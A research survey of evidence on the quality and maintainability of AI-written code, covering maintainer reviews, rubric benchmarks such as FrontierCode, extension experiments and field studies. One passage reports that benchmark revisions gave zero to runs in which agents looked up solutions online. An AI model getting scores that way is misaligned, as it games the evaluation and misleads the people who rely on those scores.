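Recognition becomes less reliable when a judge doesn't know what to look for. These two lines of Python both check whether a visitor has supplied the right secret token:

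```python
return token == expected
return hmac.compare_digest(token, expected)
```

The first line may stop comparing at the first character that differs, so an attacker who times many attempts can sometimes work out how much of a guess was right. The second line avoids this leak. A judge who has never heard of such attacks will probably prefer the first line because it is shorter, but one sentence of explanation, which she could check, would change her mind.

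Other reasons are much harder to check. Suppose an AI adds a layer of code because it predicts, correctly, that the company will need a second payment provider within two years. The judge may see this as needless complexity. An explanation helps only if she trusts the forecast, and the AI could explain a bad forecast just as fluently. Large designs are also hard to check, because if nobody can keep the whole system in mind, judges may fall back on whether it looks familiar. So people can probably recognise somewhat better code in most ordinary patches, but are less likely to recognise much better judgement about the future of a large system.

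Errors can also favour the AI. AI Futures Project cites a METR study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI assistance sped up their work. Judging one's own speed differs from comparing two patches, but the finding is a reason not to take programmers' impressions of AI at face value.

Systematic errors by judges distort a comparison more than random errors do. Suppose an AI's code and an expert's are equally good, but in 30 per cent of comparisons judges choose the AI's because its comments look more polished. The AI then wins 0.7 × 50 + 30 = 65 per cent of the verdicts. If instead the AI's code deserves to win 60 per cent of the time, but in 30 per cent of comparisons judges choose the expert's because the style is familiar, the AI wins only 0.7 × 60 = 42 per cent and appears to be worse. Collecting more verdicts would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.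 To find the bias, they would have to check some verdicts against something other than opinion, such as how much work the next change to the code took.

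## Whether maintainers would accept the code of current systems

METR's March 2026 study comes fairly close to a blind comparison of AI code with expert code. Maintainers reviewed patches one at a time, rather than choosing between two, and decided whether they would merge each one without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues that people had screened to exclude those whose tests reject valid fixes. METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches for issues in the same set,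 all of which the projects had merged.

METR put the patches into private copies of the repositories as they stood at the time, and the maintainers reviewed them on GitHub much as they would any pull request. METR first deleted debugging files the agents had left behind. It also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. Both choices helped the agents. Despite the blinding, the human patches may have had a slight advantage, since they had been part of the projects for years and a maintainer might have recognised one.

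The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, although their own projects had already merged all of them. On average they rated the human patches as 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over finishing touches that reviewers disagree about.

METR therefore treats 68 per cent as a perfect score. If maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50 per cent. Maintainers would also refuse about a third of a model's patches if they were exactly as good as the human ones, and the adjustment is meant to keep the model from losing points for that. But because the sample has only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly lie between about 55 and 81 per cent, which would put the same model's adjusted score between about 42 and 62 per cent.

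Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests. Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points. Together, these two gaps imply that somewhat under 60 per cent of the AI patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged a little over 20 per cent. So they accepted roughly four in ten of the AI patches that passed, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human ones. (METR counted patches that failed the tests as refused. To check this, it had maintainers look at 31 failures covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue.)

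Code quality explains only part of the gap, since some of the patches that passed the tests were still faulty. Models with similar test results can also differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

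### What the study leaves open

The comparison disadvantaged the agents, which had a single attempt, while most of the human patches had presumably been through review before the projects merged them. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the remaining quality problems. The reviewers also did not have continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that a project runs on every pull request, though METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. The tasks were also small, with human patches that changed about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room for design decisions.

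The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so the acceptance rates provide little evidence about the systems of late 2026. The study also provides only weak evidence on whether acceptance was catching up with test scores or falling further behind. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the difference was in the opposite direction.

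Acceptance is also a flawed standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines pull requests in which coding agents tried to make slow code faster. Of 30 fixes that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the speed-up on the main workload, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Twenty-eight of the fixes came with tests, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown that the fix worked. A model could therefore match the human acceptance rate with code that is worse in ways reviewers rarely check, though reviewers may miss the same faults in human code.

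### How FrontierCode grades a patch

For FrontierCode, the benchmark that includes the logging task, maintainers write down in advance what they would want from a patch, because reviewing every new model's patches would take too long. The first version, from June 2026, has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The agent receives a short task description and the project's guidelines on tests and style. It has to work out the rest from the repository, as a new human contributor would.

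Each task has a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Failing the others, such as readability, would not necessarily hold up a merge. For example, a rubric might give 50 points for correct behaviour, 20 for good tests, 20 for staying within the task and 10 for readable names, with all but the last as blockers. A patch whose only fault is poor names would then score 90, while one whose only fault is rewriting an unrelated file would score zero.

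The checks that programs can make go further than ordinary unit tests. One concerns the tests that the agent itself writes, which have to fail on the code as it was before the fix. If a function reads the price "1,000" as 1, for example, only the second of these tests is any use:

```python
assert parse_price("5") == 5          # passes on the old code too
assert parse_price("1,000") == 1000   # fails on the old code
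```

Many of the merged speed fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* would have failed this check. Another check limits which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may add, so it can't bury a small fix in a large rewrite.

Fixed tests can also fail a good patch, for instance by expecting a function name that the agent had no reason to choose. FrontierCode uses a language model to adapt some tests to the names and wording in the agent's patch. For qualities that are hard to test, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions, it uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades the patch against a written criterion.

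Lu and colleagues say that each person who builds a task tests its rubric by submitting a deliberately lazy or wrong solution to see whether it passes, then a valid but unusual one to see whether it fails. The builder also has to write four solutions whose scores spread across the range from 0 to 100 per cent. This is more care than most benchmarks get. Lu and colleagues also claim an 81 per cent improvement over older benchmarks, but they describe it inconsistently, in one place as fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. Both claims come from Cognition's own analysis.

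### The scores from version 1.0 to version 2.0

On version 1.0, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4 per cent on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7. These low scores attracted the most attention, but Opus 4.8 scored 34.3 per cent on Main, the hardest 100, and 51.8 per cent on all 150. Because each set contains the one before it, these averages imply that it scored about 87 per cent on the easiest 50 tasks, assuming it ran at similar settings on each set. So the model wrote patches that met nearly all of the maintainers' criteria on the easiest third of the tasks, but rarely did so on the hardest third. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the tasks' difficulty. If they used the models' own failures, the low Diamond scores are partly a result of that selection.

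The 13.4 per cent record lasted a day. Scott Wu of Cognition announced that Claude Fable 5 had reached 29.3 per cent on Diamond, in a post that begins *A new top scorer just one day after our benchmark released!*

Cognition then revised the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the new version gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online, a real risk when the tasks come from public projects. On Main, Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4 per cent in July and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 per cent by early October, according to the tracking site LLM Reference. The rise from 34.3 per cent on version 1.0 is probably due mostly to better models, given how quickly Fable 5 improved on the first Diamond score, but the revision makes it impossible to say exactly how much of the rise they account for.

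Version 2.0 followed on 27 October 2026, with different and harder tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives these scores, each at the model's best setting:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
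| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

The tasks got harder between the two columns, and no model got worse. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67 per cent more files and 89 per cent more lines than those in 1.1, and the tasks have 43 per cent more blockers. More blockers lower the scores even if a model clears each one as often as before. A model that clears each blocker nine times in ten will clear all five blockers in a task 59 per cent of the time, but all seven only 48 per cent.

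This can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-6 Astra and SWE-2 were 3 points apart on version 1.1 but are 19 apart on 2.0, so the new tasks seem to require something that Astra does much more reliably. This may be what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if a task describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part nearby, a thorough agent fixes both.

Maintainers might accept more of Opus 5.5's patches than its score of 45.5 per cent suggests, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on style. The share of patches that pass is therefore at least as high as the score. If the passing patches earned 85 per cent of the available points on average, about 54 per cent of all its patches would have passed.

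The version 2.0 table predates the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released between 9 and 18 November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic reports that one of these, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 69.9 per cent on another coding benchmark, FrontierSWE v2, compared with 62.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. Programs do all the grading on that benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of whether a maintainer would like the code. It still suggests that newer models could exceed the 45.5 per cent recorded in October.

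### How far to trust the grading

Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent that runs on models from other companies and is one of the systems used in testing. It's hard to say which way this would bias the results, because Cognition gains from the message that coding is far from solved and needs a specialist, but also from showing that its product works. Its staff don't seem to rely much on benchmarks. Alberti, one of the people behind FrontierCode, says "we trust no eval" in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional piece about Cognition's use of Claude. When a new model comes out, Cognition's best engineers spend a day working with it and ask whether they would keep the code.

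The tasks are private, which is sensible because a model that had seen the solutions in training could score well without any judgement. But outsiders therefore can't check whether a blocker is reasonable. The logging task suggests that some are debatable. A patch that prints exactly the right text scores zero there because of how it handles the second line of a warning. A strict maintainer might well refuse such a patch, but another might merge it and fix the lines herself.

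The LLM judge adds further uncertainty because it may be lenient towards code that resembles its own, which would help some models more than others. The maintainers' criteria limit this, since a narrow question such as "does the patch use the project's existing error class?" leaves less room for taste than a general question about whether the code is good. The most useful check would be how often the judge agrees with the maintainer who wrote the criterion, but Lu and colleagues do not report this.

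Other benchmarks with rubrics give some support to the general picture. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests agents on tasks that experts wrote for codebases the agents have never seen, and it too withholds credit for changes that a reviewer would reject. About one run in ten loses credit this way. The strongest models lose the most, perhaps because they have more credit to lose. Four models that score within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, which uses only tests, are spread over 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The two benchmarks also differ in many other ways, including the tasks and the software that runs the agents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

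Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* comes closer to measuring quality, because one of its three parts consists of 70 refactoring tasks, in which the code already works and the agent has to improve its structure. To pass a task, the agent has to meet every mandatory item in the rubric and pass any automated checks.

All-or-nothing grading of this kind lowers scores. The benchmark's part on understanding code asks the agent how a large system behaves, and the best models fully answer about 30 per cent of the questions. Each question's rubric has 12.3 items on average. If the items were independent, a model that met each one 91 per cent of the time would fully answer only about 30 per cent of the questions, and an expert who overlooked one item in twenty would fully answer just over half. Without a human score, it's hard to know whether 30 per cent is poor.

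### The missing human score

FrontierCode has the same problem. Cognition's researchers solved a random subset of the version 1.0 tasks to make sure that the instructions were clear and the grading fair, but Lu and colleagues don't report how they scored. Cognition doesn't give a human score alongside the version 2.0 results either. Opus 5.5 would already be ahead of experienced programmers who were new to these projects if they scored 30 per cent under the same conditions, but far behind them if they scored 80 per cent.

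It is doubtful that experts would score close to 100, even though maintainers wrote the criteria, because in METR's study maintainers refused a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. Cognition's work on the reference solutions also suggests this. In 80 per cent of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, and Cognition says that its audits often found subtle problems in the original code. In one case an agent found a security hole in the merged version, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after people had checked it. Some of the original patches would presumably fail the benchmark's blockers. Grading them all and publishing the result would take little work, and would at least show how well ordinary accepted code meets this standard.

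Even if people did the scoring, the benchmark would be better at detecting code that matches an expert's than code that surpasses it. The rubric describes what one maintainer wanted. If a patch solves the problem in a way the maintainer hadn't thought of but would prefer, it still can't score above 100 per cent and might fail a blocker. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) avoids this limit. It removes the main contribution from the code that researchers published with a paper, and an agent must build something that beats the original on the paper's workloads. This test can detect code better than the expert's, but only where a program can measure the result.

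The choice of tasks also limits what FrontierCode can show about contextual decisions. A fair task can only require what a contributor could learn from the description and the repository, such as project conventions, existing helper functions and bugs that occur in two places. This excludes what the sales team promised a customer and most guesses about what the product will need next year. The models' failures on FrontierCode therefore come mostly from overlooking facts they could have found. More careful searching might prevent many of these failures, so they are weak evidence for the sceptic's claim that models lack labelled examples of good judgement. A perfect score would be equally weak evidence against that claim.

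*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general doubt about construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what people take it to measure. The paper examines nine benchmarks that AI companies cite when they release models, including FrontierCode and SWE Atlas. Code quality can't be measured directly, so separate evidence is needed that a benchmark's scores reflect it.

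Berndt and colleagues had to infer what most of the benchmarks were meant to measure, because the designers hadn't defined it. They put FrontierCode in this group and labelled its target "coding capability". That seems a little harsh, since Lu and colleagues say plainly that they want to know whether a maintainer would merge the patch. The complaint about evidence is stronger. They point out that a rubric score is a language model's judgement against criteria chosen beforehand, and that researchers still have to establish how well it reflects quality beyond functional correctness. They don't conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid, and they call the rubrics in FrontierCode and SWE Atlas a good starting point.

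Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Cognition could mix a few hundred patches from FrontierCode runs with human patches for the same tasks and have maintainers decide blind which to merge, as METR did. If the patches they accepted were the ones with high scores, the rubric would be a reasonable substitute for their judgement. The test would also produce a human baseline. It would be harder to test whether maintainers' judgement predicts how well the code holds up over later changes.

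## Whether the code stays workable as it is extended

A maintainer who merges a patch is partly guessing how easy the code will be to change later, and only later changes can show whether she was right. Having human programmers make the same changes to two versions of a program is slow and expensive, but coding agents make this experiment much easier to run. Unlike a human programmer, an agent can also attempt the same change on both versions without remembering its first attempt.

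### The same change on human and agent code

Patel and colleagues, who described the pairs of functions that treat missing data differently, use agents this way in an experiment called CodeThread:

1. The researchers take a task from an existing benchmark, with its issue, its tests and the code as it stood before the fix.
2. They delete the bodies of certain functions but leave the names and parameters in place.
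3. A language model describes what the missing functions should do, and a coding agent writes them again.
4. There are now two versions of the repository, one with the original human functions and one with the agent's. The researchers keep the task only if the agent's version passes the tests that the original passed and doesn't happen to fix the issue already.
5. The agent tries to resolve the benchmark's issue in each version, and the benchmark's tests decide whether it has succeeded.

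An invented example shows how the author of the functions could matter. The first function below is the original and the second is the agent's:

```python
def discount(codes, code):
    return codes[code]           # an unknown code causes an error

def discount(codes, code):
    return codes.get(code, 0)    # an unknown code means no discount
```

Both versions pass any test that uses only valid codes. Suppose the later issue is to show a message when a customer mistypes a code. The checkout page can do this in the original version by catching the error, but the agent's version raises no error, so the same fix does nothing. A careful agent would notice this, but it is an extra detail to keep track of.

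Patel and colleagues found 1,377 suitable tasks in four benchmarks, covering 78 repositories and ten programming languages. They tested four models from 2025 and early 2026. After step 4, the models had 406 tasks in common. The success rates for each kind of task imply these totals:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 | 191 | −6.2 |
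| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 |

The four models did worse on agent code in 12 of 16 comparisons across four benchmarks. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5 did slightly better on agent code in two benchmarks, Claude did better in one and MiniMax tied in one. The models shared only 16 tasks on FeatBench, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points there is a single task and GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points is two. Averaged over the models, the drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring.

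Across every task that each model attempted, the two versions led to different outcomes 454 times. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 292 of these cases (64.3 per cent) and only on the agent code in 162 (35.7 per cent). Each agent had one run per version, and agents sometimes fail at a task they would solve on a second try, so luck must account for many cases on both sides. But luck should favour neither side, and a fair coin would produce a split this uneven far less than once in a million tries. The true odds are less extreme, because the same task can appear once for each model. The difference of 130 cases is about 5 per cent of all the pairs of runs.

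Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which version would succeed when only one did. Cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and two measures of the size of the rewritten functions did not predict this. The best predictor in those functions was whether the agent had changed how they checked inputs or handled errors. Such a change multiplied the odds that only the human version would succeed by 1.83. For example, a 60 per cent chance without the change would rise to about 73 per cent with it.

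All the features together accounted for little of the variation in outcomes. A language model examined 262 failures on agent code and traced only about a fifth of the failing tests to a difference in behaviour the agent had introduced in the first step. The causes of most of the others are unknown.

The comparison also favors the human functions because the people who wrote the later fix and its tests were working with the original code. A test may check for the exact error that the original function raised, so an agent's function that raises a different but equally sensible error could fail. The repositories are also public, so the models may have seen the original functions in training. On the other hand, step 4 removes the agents' worst work by discarding any version that breaks an existing test. Patel and colleagues say that this step keeps a large majority of tasks, but on SWE-bench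 Verified they report results for only 186 to 233 of the 441, depending on the model.

So agents from this period wrote code that was somewhat harder for agents to build on, and the usual static measures did not explain why. Because the experiment involves only one later change and no human programmers, it cannot show whether the disadvantage grows over many changes or whether people would find the agents' code harder to extend.

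### Agents extending their own programs

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests agents on extending their own code for longer, with 36 programming problems split into 196 stages. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it. At each stage the agent sees the new requirements and its existing code, but not its earlier conversation or the tests.

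None of the 15 models completed a whole problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8 per cent of the stages. This measure is strict because the tests from earlier stages still apply, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1 per cent of the stages, and the tests of core behaviour at 66.8 per cent.

Orlanski and colleagues also measure "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity in its most complex functions. They multiply each function's cyclomatic complexity by the square root of its number of lines, then calculate the share of the total that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, which counts as 20 × 10 = 200, and ten functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 2, which count as 8 each. Erosion is then 200 /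 280 = 71 per cent. If a programmer splits the large function into four, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 6, erosion falls to zero, whether or not the split was sensible.

Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs. In one of them, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The agent had written a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of a shared helper. Verbosity, a second measure that counts lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of needless code, rose in 75.5 per cent of runs.

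Erosion averaged 68 per cent in the agents' programs, compared with 34 per cent in 473 open-source Python repositories, and rose about five times as fast per step. But the repositories are mostly established projects, while the agents were adding whole features to small new programs, so the steps involve different amounts of work. Also, no human programmers attempted the same problems.

Three of the models also received an instruction listing wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid. The table gives results without and with this instruction:

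| | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64% → 42% | 46% → 31% | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% → 28% | 33% → 24% | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% → 21% | 32% → 21% | 14.8% → 9.2% |
| Human repositories | 34% | 19% | – |

With one extra instruction, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs with less erosion than the average human repository. Some of the erosion evidently came from how the models write by default, since they could already write tidier code when asked.

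Across the models and prompts tested, quality still worsened by about 1.3 percentage points per stage, although GPT-5.4's code improved between the first and last stages under this instruction. If erosion rose at that rate, a program with 21 per cent erosion would reach the human average after ten more stages. Telling an agent to write clean code doesn't seem to make it reorganise existing code that no longer suits new requirements.

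The last column of the table casts doubt on the idea that erosion and verbosity made the later stages fail. When the agents wrote much cleaner code, they passed the same number of those stages or fewer. The instruction may have distracted them from correctness and cancelled out a real benefit of cleaner code, but the experiment gives little reason to treat a low erosion score as proof that code is easy to extend.

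*SWE-CI* starts from human code instead. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 100 pairs of snapshots from the histories of real projects, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart, and asked agents to make the earlier snapshot in each pair behave like the later one. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. The score gives more weight to later rounds, so it penalises early shortcuts that cause trouble afterwards.

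Most of the 20 models broke at least one working test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. But the prompts forbid both agents to run tests, and a separate program runs them after each round. Few programmers would work that way, and agents that could test their own changes would presumably break less. It is also hard to judge how bad the result is, because nobody tested people under the same rules.

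Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the human version in cases where the agents succeeded. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than the humans on Pylint, a linter that checks things like naming and line length. All 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index, which combines cyclomatic complexity and other static measures. The agents also changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues conclude that models learn local conventions better than good structure, and that the extra lines people write are an investment in the future. They may be right, but the prompt told the agents to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope, so the agents were partly following instructions.

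Static measures can also make code look better designed than it is. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) compared Java versions of a board game written by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models with versions postgraduate students wrote for an assignment. The models' programs were generally simpler and had fewer code smells for their size. But they represented fewer of the things in the rules, such as players, pits and stores, as separate parts of the program. The researchers regard this as oversimplification, though they did not test whether it made the programs harder to change. The students were also in the first weeks of a course, so they are a modest standard for comparison.

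### More code, worse code or less review

Field studies show what happens when people choose the tasks, correct the AI's work and decide what to keep. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had no Cursor configuration file. It dated each adoption by the first appearance of such a file, between January 2024 and March 2025.

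Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the two groups' changes over time. Suppose warnings from a static analyser rise from 100 to 150 in adopting projects and from 100 to 115 in the others. The method attributes 35 of the extra 50 warnings to Cursor. This is reasonable if the two groups would have changed similarly without Cursor, but a team may adopt a new tool because it is about to start a burst of work.

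In the first month, Cursor users added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. This gain had disappeared after two months, while warnings stayed about 30 per cent higher and complexity 41 per cent higher. Larger projects usually have more of both, so these increases alone don't show that the code got worse. But He and colleagues find that complexity increased even after they allowed for changes in the pace of development, and that the accumulated warnings and complexity slowed later work. That slowdown is fairly direct evidence that the code had become harder to extend. The tools studied are now old, and the projects were mostly small, with half having no more than three contributors.

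*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of quantity by comparing AI-generated and human code of similar length. The researchers looked for AI-generated code written up to the end of 2025 by searching for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched about 37,000 functions and other small units, and 7,500 whole files, with older human code from the same repositories.

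The AI and human code were structurally very similar. Security and defect checks raised 10.0 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code, although serious alerts were about equally common. Fourteen per cent of the lines in AI code were duplicates, compared with 28 per cent in human code. Developers decided which AI code to keep, often after editing it, so these figures can't show what the models would have produced alone. People who label their AI code may also be more careful than those who don't.

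The AI code received more changes over the following 30 and 90 days, and took longer to settle. Mao and colleagues see this as a sign that AI code needs more maintenance later, mostly in a small share of cases. But they took the human code only from periods when the project's size was stable, and did not require this of the AI code, so some of the difference could arise because the AI code came from busier periods.

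Follow-up changes are hard to interpret. A file may receive few changes because it is good, because nobody uses it or because developers are afraid to change it. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) finds that AI-generated files receive about half as many commits as human-written files in their first month, and that the gap narrows from the fourth month.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, examined how much the choice of method explains such disagreements. They tracked 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and compared how long agent and human lines lasted before someone changed them, using 88 combinations of defensible method choices. Code from agents supervised by a person, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

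For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as separate evidence, people changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories. This method can mislead, because one commit that reformats 10,000 lines would count as 10,000 pieces of evidence. When the researchers accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

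This makes simple reports about "churn", the rate at which people rewrite recent code, hard to rely on. Some of the best-known reports come from GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring programming work. Rahman and colleagues describe GitClear's reports as the earliest sign that people revise AI-assisted code more often. But the reports use totals over millions of changed lines, so a rise in churn while AI use is growing doesn't show that people were rewriting the AI's lines. GitClear also stands to gain if companies decide to watch their code more closely.

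Weaker review can hide a decline in code quality or cause one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company that had set its developers a "2x" target. Pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier level, while reverts, which undo earlier changes, rose to 1.4 times theirs. Reverts per pull request therefore fell by about a fifth. The share of pull requests merged hardly changed.

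This looks like good news about the code, but the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The study warns that a steady merge rate is weak evidence when the review process has changed. Reverts are better evidence, because people tend to notice a broken product even if nobody read the code. But reverts mostly catch changes that soon cause trouble, and developers seldom revert a change because its design will slow down next year's work.

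A wider survey suggests that reviewers' comments have become a poor guide to code quality too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, pull requests with traceable AI use were getting 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines from human reviewers as pull requests had in early 2024. Other pull requests were getting 46 per cent as many. Fewer comments on AI code are weak evidence that it has improved, because reviewers also comment less on code with no sign of AI use.

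None of these field studies measures the quality of AI code separately from the effects of what people do around it. The Cursor study comes closest to showing harm to later work. The matched comparison suggests that AI code that developers have checked and kept can look much like their own.

### Whether better models make messy code matter less

Someone who expects rapid progress could reply that future models will also repair existing code, so a tangled program that an agent can't extend today may take a later one only an afternoon to fix. If so, the slow decline in SlopCodeBench is a temporary problem, and a company could rationally accept messy code now and have it cleaned up later.

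There is some evidence that newer models are better at keeping code workable as they extend it. In SWE-CI, each provider's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and models from 2026 improved by more than their predecessors had. OpenAI's models also improved in SlopCodeBench. Erosion fell from 73 per cent with GPT-5.2 Codex to 49 per cent with GPT-5.5, and the share of stages that passed every test rose from 9.7 to 14.8 per cent. But Anthropic's models showed no such trend, so a model can get better at most coding tasks without getting better at keeping its code workable. Erosion was 70 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5 and 76 per cent with Opus 4.7, and the pass rate fell from 9.2 to 8.2 per cent.

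CodeThread, SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI all used models older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The newer models' scores on FrontierCode suggest that their patches satisfy maintainers' criteria more often, but nobody builds on those patches afterwards. Field studies lag even further behind new models because researchers have to wait for the code to age. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) observes that existing work mostly looks at static measures and short periods, and that the long-term effects are still poorly understood.

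Better performance on new tasks is also only indirect evidence of how much work it takes to repair existing code. A direct test would have a newer model reorganise half of the final programs from SlopCodeBench, then compare the work needed to add the next feature to the reorganised programs and to the rest, counting the work of reorganising. The nearest evidence so far is Trivedi and Schmitt's clean-up of a Java library, in which an agent removed three quarters of the warnings but hardly reduced the code's complexity.

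How easy repair can become probably depends on what is wrong. An agent can untangle a 240-line function using only the code, and tests can check that its behaviour stays the same. But in the discount function above, a later agent that finds `codes.get(code, 0)` can't tell from the code whether someone decided that unknown discount codes should give no discount or an earlier agent filled in a convenient default. Unless somebody recorded the original requirement, even a better model has to ask or guess, and by then other parts of the program may depend on the default.

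## How many labelled examples of contextual decisions exist

Programmers sometimes explain in a code comment, review thread or design document why they chose a default value. The sceptic's second and third premises are that a model needs such records, or verdicts from another source, to learn contextual decisions well, and that few exist.

### What the existing records leave out

Public code is the largest record of contextual decisions. Many code models train on The Stack, a family of public code collections. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* puts the second version at about 900 billion tokens in more than 600 programming languages, or roughly 90 billion lines if a line averages ten tokens. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a stricter selection from The Stack, limited to permissive licences and filtered for quality, that contains 283 billion tokens. But nearly all of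 this code shows what somebody chose and omits the alternatives and the reasons. A model trained on ten thousand files that contain `codes.get(code, 0)` learns that the pattern is common, but not how often the default was a mistake.

Commit histories also show the order in which programmers changed their code. If a programmer replaces one version of a function with another, she presumably thought the second was better, so the pair is a rough labelled example. Bug fixes are the clearest case, but developers of training collections have not always used them. According to Tech Trenches' *AI Is a Mirror of Our Engineering Culture*, an essay by an engineering manager, the 2025 paper *Cracks in The Stack* found that The Stack's second version contained bugs and security holes that programmers had already fixed in the same repositories. The usual clean-up methods did not remove the broken code.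 Training on the broken versions is bad for a model, but pairing each one with its fix produces a labelled example with little extra work.

Commits that change a design are harder to use as labelled examples. The new version may be better, or the requirements may have changed, and a message such as "refactor payment code" doesn't show which.

Pull requests come closest to what the sceptic asks for, because each one pairs a change with a decision to merge or refuse it. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a training collection with 4 million pull requests from the 10,000 most popular GitHub repositories and 6 million from Python projects. Together they total 68.6 billion tokens, or about 7,000 per pull request. *OctoLong* (2026) lists a smaller public set of 2.3 million samples of issue reports and pull-request discussions.

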